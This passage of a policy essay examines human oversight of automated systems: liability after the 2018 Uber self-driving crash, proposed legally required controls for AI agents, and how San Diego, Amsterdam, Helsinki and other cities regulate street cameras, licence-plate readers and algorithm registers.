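Chiodo and colleagues argue that the words "effective" in the AI Act and "meaningful" in guidance on the GDPR rule out trivial monitoring. They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction, which lets people correct a calculation before it is finished. Involved interaction makes sense for credit decisions, which can wait, but much less for a house with forty devices, because nobody has time to interact that closely with each one. If a heater starts to smoke, people need a simple way to stop it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that involved interaction isn't better in every context and can tire people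 out.

They also argue that greater influence makes responsibility harder to assign, because each answer changes what the software does next, which in turn changes how the person answers. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but they treat predicting a result as the same as explaining it afterwards. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow up to about a million possible paths, but a log records the one that was taken. If the software is deterministic, an investigator can replay the log with one answer changed. Some uncertainty remains because the person might then have answered later questions differently. Good logs reduce this trade-off but don't remove it, so Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping them looks short for harm that comes to light slowly.

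### Who is responsible after an accident

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in the United States. An employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues' account of the official investigation, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It had no category for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before the impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before.

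The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might well have braked in time. But she had spent 19 minutes with nothing to do except watch, which people are known to do badly. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but she alone faced criminal liability. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

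Article 14 would not have settled such a case, even in Europe, because road vehicles have separate EU rules. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts look to British cases in which workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords held each employer liable for its share of the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure would pay 30 per cent of the damages. Courts could similarly divide liability among a manufacturer, an operating company and an overseer according to how much each increased the risk.

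One weakness of the comparison is that Parliament changed the rule for this cancer within months, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one liable employer. Otherwise, victims would have lost part of their compensation whenever an employer was bankrupt. An injured bystander would have the same problem if a court assigned 40 per cent of the damages to a remote operator on a low wage. It would be fairer to let the bystander claim everything from the companies and leave them to divide the cost. An overseer who acted maliciously or with serious negligence could still be liable, an exception that Chiodo and colleagues also make.

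### Regulating the controls themselves

Most home assistants fall outside Article 14, but lawmakers could still regulate their controls. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in general, noting that many countries already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Users and inspectors can see a button, and a company can't make it work without changing the software behind it.

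Feng and colleagues analysed 22 publicly available systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and identified six features that the law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise sensitive steps
- rules that users can set, for example on when the agent must ask for approval
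- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing whether the agent is still confined to its sandbox, the closed-off area in which it is supposed to work

Developers already have commercial reasons to provide some of these features, but Feng and colleagues want legal requirements so that companies can't remove them later for convenience or profit. They would first regulate the features that companies have the least commercial incentive to provide, such as information about the sandbox. They also warn that a feature can fail even when it is provided. For example, users may stop paying attention in watch mode, and a company can hide the memory settings deep in a menu.

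A rule on interruption would have to define what happens to an action that has already started. The agent might abort it, finish the current step or reverse it. For physical devices, the rule would also need to require a safe state, as Article 14 does.

The 22 systems are software, and the proposal is designed for a screen and a user. Lawmakers could cover guests without an account by requiring a control on the device, or a spoken command that works for anyone in the room. Feng and colleagues want independent evaluators to verify that each feature behaves as expected. An evaluator testing a home assistant could time how long a first-time user takes to stop it while it is lowering a blind.

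## Public oversight of sensors and automation in cities

Someone walking past a camera on a lamp post has no switch or account to control it with, and no host to ask. Residents often overlook the sensors their city has put up, according to Amsterdam Smart City, a platform for urban projects. Those who do notice a sensor still can't tell why it is there, what it measures or for whom. Van Andel, Bussemaker and colleagues raise these questions in *Sensor Registry as a Base Layer for Smart Cities* (2021).

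WKAR's *Lansing City Council asks mayor, police to end use of Flock cameras* (2026) mentions a resident of Lansing, Michigan, who has changed her routes through the city to avoid cameras that read number plates. Avoiding the cameras is her only way to refuse to be recorded, and it works only for those she knows about.

In public places, people have to intervene collectively, mostly through institutions, because individual switches would let a few people decide for everyone. If 5,000 people use a street each day and one in a thousand turns off its camera, the camera goes off five times a day, regardless of what the other 4,995 people want.

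| Option | Who can start it | What people learn | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approval | The department that wants the device, or the council at a review | The purpose, cost and rules of use | The purchase or continued use |
| Impact assessment or advisory board | The department, often because a local rule requires it | Likely harms and missing safeguards | Nothing, unless the council acts on it |
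| Public register | The device's owner, by reporting it | The type of device, its owner and whether it handles personal data | At most, devices that owners fail to report |
| Sign | The operator | What the device senses and whom to contact | Nothing |
| Independent audit | The council, an audit office or a contract | Who used the data, and whether they followed the rules | Nothing, unless somebody acts on the findings |
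| Complaint or appeal | The person affected | The evidence in her case | Usually one decision, such as a fine |
| Suspension or removal | The council, the mayor or a court | The reasons for ending the deployment | The whole deployment |

### Approval before installation

San Diego has tried several of these options on its street cameras. In 2016, the city signed contracts for more than 3,000 "smart" streetlights as part of a plan to save energy. The lights had cameras, but the city didn't tell the public about them for three years, as Abramsky reports in *San Diego’s AI Battlefield Heats Up* (2026). During that time, the police used the recordings in criminal investigations. After protests, the city cut off police access in 2020.

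San Diego's city council passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022. According to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech Away From Police*, the ordinance gives the council the final say over new surveillance technology and requires a yearly review of technology already in use. A Privacy Advisory Board of residents and specialists examines each technology first. The police can still use unapproved technology in an emergency, and employees working on behalf of federal agencies are exempt.

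The board can only advise. In June 2023, all six members present opposed a police plan for cameras and automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) on 500 streetlights, according to La Jolla Light's *Pitch for smart streetlights from San Diego police gets resounding ‘no’* (2023). The council approved the plate readers that year by six votes to three, as OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025) reports.

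In November 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the city to stop using the readers until the police had corrected several failings. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board asked for a written assurance from Flock Safety, which supplies the readers, that it had followed the city's rules and that nobody had gained unreported access to the data. The board also wanted a qualified person to review Flock's audits, a proper response to residents' complaints, and a written division of duties between the police and the city's IT department. The same evening, according to the board's minutes (2026), members supported the revised rules for using the readers. They were evidently more worried about whether anyone could show that the police and Flock were following the rules than about the rules themselves.

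A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the recommendation, according to 10News. In December, the full council voted five to three to keep the readers. The board did have some influence. The police told the council that working with it had led them to expand audits, improve public reports and tighten the rules on sharing data (Times of San Diego, 2025).

A city council can overrule an advisory body to end a camera programme as well as to keep one. In Albany, Oregon, a public safety commission recommended turning a plate reader back on, but the council voted four to two to end the programme, according to KLCC's *Albany City Council decides against reactivating Flock camera* (2026).

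An impact assessment is most useful before a city has paid for the equipment and the police have come to rely on it. Lansing already had 26 cameras in August 2026, when its council made a non-binding request that the city end its contracts and sign no similar ones until it had completed a privacy assessment. Pflugerville, Texas, has since adopted stricter rules for new technology. FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* describes a commission of residents that reviews proposals, council approval for high-risk products, and a yearly public report.

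### Registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki

Since December 2021, companies, research institutes and public bodies have had to report the sensors they place in Amsterdam's public spaces. An online map shows each sensor's type, its owner and whether it processes personal data (Wray, *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for sensors*, 2021). The requirement covers mobile sensors and those already installed. If an owner ignores warnings, the city can remove the sensor at the owner's expense, according to The Living Library.

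City slides hosted by the University of Twente (2021) describe a system in which sensor owners notify the city but don't need a permit. Purely personal or household use is exempt, so a resident's video doorbell may be missing from the map even if it films the pavement. The City of Amsterdam also acknowledges in its software documentation that the reporting form gives no immediate feedback on incorrect data and that people can't edit their entries. The map can therefore easily become wrong if an owner moves or replaces a sensor.

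Amsterdam and Helsinki also launched registers of algorithms in 2020, each with only a few systems. Helsinki started with four chatbots and software for managing library collections, according to The Next Web. Amsterdam's entries now also appear in the Dutch national register, and their quality varies. The Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement* entry on parking, updated in July 2026, lists three assessments, including one on data protection. Its *Sound sensors* entry describes a street sensor that classifies sounds by type of source. In September 2025, the entry listed the sensor as in use and "low impact", but the field for an impact assessment was empty, so residents could not see how the city had judged the sensor's impact.

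Helsinki's register covers all the AI systems the city currently uses, is constantly updated, and lets residents send feedback, according to the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*. The city's own account doesn't show how many people use the register or whether feedback has ever changed a system.

A resident may need both a sensor map and an algorithm register to trace what happens to her data. The map can show her who owns the camera on her street but not how software uses the pictures. The register can describe the software without showing where the cameras are, so a shared reference number would connect the two records.

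### Signs and audits

With a sign, people can learn about a sensor without searching a website. The sign might read, "This camera counts bicycles and stores no pictures. City traffic department, sensor 412." People could use the number to find the sensor's register entry. However, they may not read the sign, just as most participants in Zeng and Roesner's home study never noticed a permanent notification about nearby devices. Those who do read it may already be in the camera's view.

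A sign can also become false when a camera's software is updated. Abramsky reports that many contracts for street cameras let companies update the software without local approval. An update could let a camera that counts bicycles recognise faces, although the camera would look the same. The contract should therefore require approval for every new function, and a new sign before the function starts.

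Audits can reveal what people on the street can't see, but how much they reveal depends on who carries them out and what they check. San Diego's police audited searches of the plate-reader data every week. The Privacy Advisory Board found that nobody in the city seemed to be reviewing Flock's own audits, and that the report Flock had supplied didn't cover privacy. The available access logs probably covered only San Diego's part of the system, not the Amazon servers it ran on, so the board asked for a signed assurance. This is weaker evidence than an inspection because the company vouches for itself.

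In 2026, a reporter revealed that internal investigators had used the licence plate readers to track an officer and a woman he was suspected of having a relationship with. She was a victim of domestic violence and not a suspect in any crime. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, the police confirmed that at least six internal investigations of officers had used the readers, but denied any misuse. An audit that covers only unauthorised searches will not flag a search that the department authorised. An outside auditor could have asked whether the council knew about this use of the readers.

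### Appeals, suspension and removal

Amsterdam's parking enforcement gives people a clear way to challenge a decision. A camera car scans number plates, and if a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for an explanation, such as unloading. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter. If the parked car's owner is fined, they have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, with bystanders blurred.

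This can cancel a fine, but a pedestrian whom the car has only filmed has no fine to appeal and would have to challenge the recording itself. In San Diego, the local foundation of the American Civil Liberties Union brought such a challenge in September 2026. It asked a court to stop the use of plate readers, remove the streetlight cameras and delete the data, according to KPBS's *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* (2026).

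The council acted before the court did. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police's permission to use plate readers, and five to two to withdraw permission for the smart streetlights. Five votes were enough to end the use of plate readers, but the mayor could have vetoed the decision, and overriding a veto would have taken six votes. He gave up the veto after a sixth member publicly turned against the readers.

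The ordinance's yearly review gave the council a regular, legal way to end the deployment, but 11 months earlier the council had kept the readers against the board's advice. Public pressure changed the council's decision. In those 11 months, fear of immigration raids had grown, people had sued over alleged misidentifications, and the story about the tracked woman had appeared.

After permission is withdrawn, the cameras stay up until the city and Flock agree on how to take them down. After the earlier cut-off in 2020, the streetlight cameras kept recording even though the police had no access, according to KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says ‘no’ to streetlight camera plan* (2023). A decision to end a deployment should therefore set separate dates for ending recording, deleting the data and removing the equipment. The council of League City, Texas, set at least one deadline in advance by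 resolving to disable the city's cameras within 72 hours if voters rejected them in November 2026, according to Houston Public Media's *League City to disable Flock cameras if voters reject them in November* (2026).

Some councils can't order a shutdown. St. Paul's could only ask the mayor and the county to stop using Flock cameras, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul City Council calls for end to Flock cameras*. A city can also drop a company but keep the technology. Reno cancelled its contract with Flock and switched to a competitor, Axon. The Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock contracts, citing privacy, but were preparing to install hundreds of Axon plate readers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). San Diego's decision avoids this because it covers plate readers from any supplier until the council decides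 otherwise.

Removal also has drawbacks. San Diego's police credit the 500 cameras with helping to solve 941 cases and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. That is fewer than two solved cases per camera in almost three years, but some of those crimes were serious. The figures don't show how many cases the police would have solved without the cameras. The board had asked for this kind of context a year earlier, such as the total number of homicides to compare with the 11 in which the readers had helped.

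### A camera car that people can contest

Contestability by design means designing an AI system, and the organisation around it, so that people can dispute the system. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues explored the idea with a two-minute video about an imaginary car that finds rubbish on Amsterdam's streets. They asked seven experts to assess a draft. They then showed the finished video to 17 city employees who worked with AI, and interviewed each of these employees.

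In the video, residents feel watched, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official, and receive a decision. The city then displays the car's purpose on its side, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the pictures, and retrains the model regularly.

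Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to identify five ways a dispute can lead to change. Residents can appeal individual decisions, help develop the system, or help make the policy behind it. The city can also look for patterns across appeals and report them to the developers or to the politicians. Suppose the parking car keeps fining vans that unload outside a market. An appeal can cancel one fine, and a pattern of appeals could lead developers to change how the system handles unloading. But if the parking rule itself is unreasonable, only the politicians can change it.

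The employees broadly supported the idea but described 13 obstacles. Several concerned knowledge. Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people's likenesses. Officials could be mistaken too, and one described how colleagues had presented an "intersection over union" of 0.8 as 80 per cent accuracy. This measure compares the area that the software marks with the area an object really occupies:

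intersection over union = shared area / total area covered by either

A score of 0.8 means that the two areas largely coincide, not that the software is right eight times out of ten.

Other obstacles were organisational. Departments passed complaints to one another, and those that carried out a policy often didn't see handling disputes as their job. Contracts with suppliers typically ran for three years, and the city couldn't add requirements during that time. Moving a successful pilot into daily use could take three to five years. Talking to everyone who complained would require more staff, and one employee said the city was already two years behind on freedom of information requests.

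The employees also worried about fairness. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and so get better service. The camera car was partly meant to correct this, but the same neighbourhoods could regain their advantage if every complaint changed the system. The city would have to weigh complaints against evidence from places where few people complain.

The study is good evidence of what officials expect to go wrong, but ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, and Alfrink and colleagues interviewed no residents. They also had no working system to test, so the study can't show whether contestability would reduce errors or how much it would cost.

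### Delay, low turnout and capture

Critics of public oversight can point to its slow pace in San Diego. The original ordinance covered more than 300 existing technologies and required a meeting about each in all nine council districts, or about 2,700 meetings a year. By the summer of 2023, the city had not fully reviewed any of the technologies, and the council extended the deadline by three years to September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*.

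This is a strong argument against reviewing every technology the same way, but a weaker one against reviewing license plate readers. A city could approve air-quality sensors as a group and spend its time on systems that identify or track people. In San Diego, existing technologies stayed in use while their reviews were late, so departments had little reason to hurry. If permission for high-risk systems expired without a review, departments would have to stop using them.

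Few people attend routine meetings. One resident counted five members of the public at a presentation on police body cameras. Minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) from March list one in-person comment and no online comments on its committees' reports. Yet the council chamber overflowed when the plate readers came to a vote in December 2025, so low turnout may reflect the topic or the format more than indifference to surveillance. City employees in Amsterdam suggested paying participants and holding events at local festivals, though those who attend may still not be representative of the city's residents.

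An oversight body can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the people it oversees or another organised interest. Even a board that hasn't been captured depends on the department it oversees for information. In 2023, San Diego's board sent the police 111 questions about the streetlights, and the police refused to answer some of them. Brian Hofer, who then chaired Oakland's privacy commission and had advised San Diego on its ordinance, blamed both sides in *It’s Time for City Hall to Hit Reset on Surveillance Oversight* (2023). He wrote that the police had left out information that the law required and wouldn't meet board members to work on the policy, but that the board had demanded a contract that didn't exist because the ordinance barred the police from seeking one before the board's review.

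Independent experts would make a board less dependent on the police department. San Diego's board complained in 2025 that the city had no paid professional privacy staff, unlike some other cities. Such staff could check technical claims and tell the board's volunteer members which documents exist at each stage. The council could also require the police to answer the board's questions by a fixed date, and it could publish its reasons whenever it rejects the board's advice.
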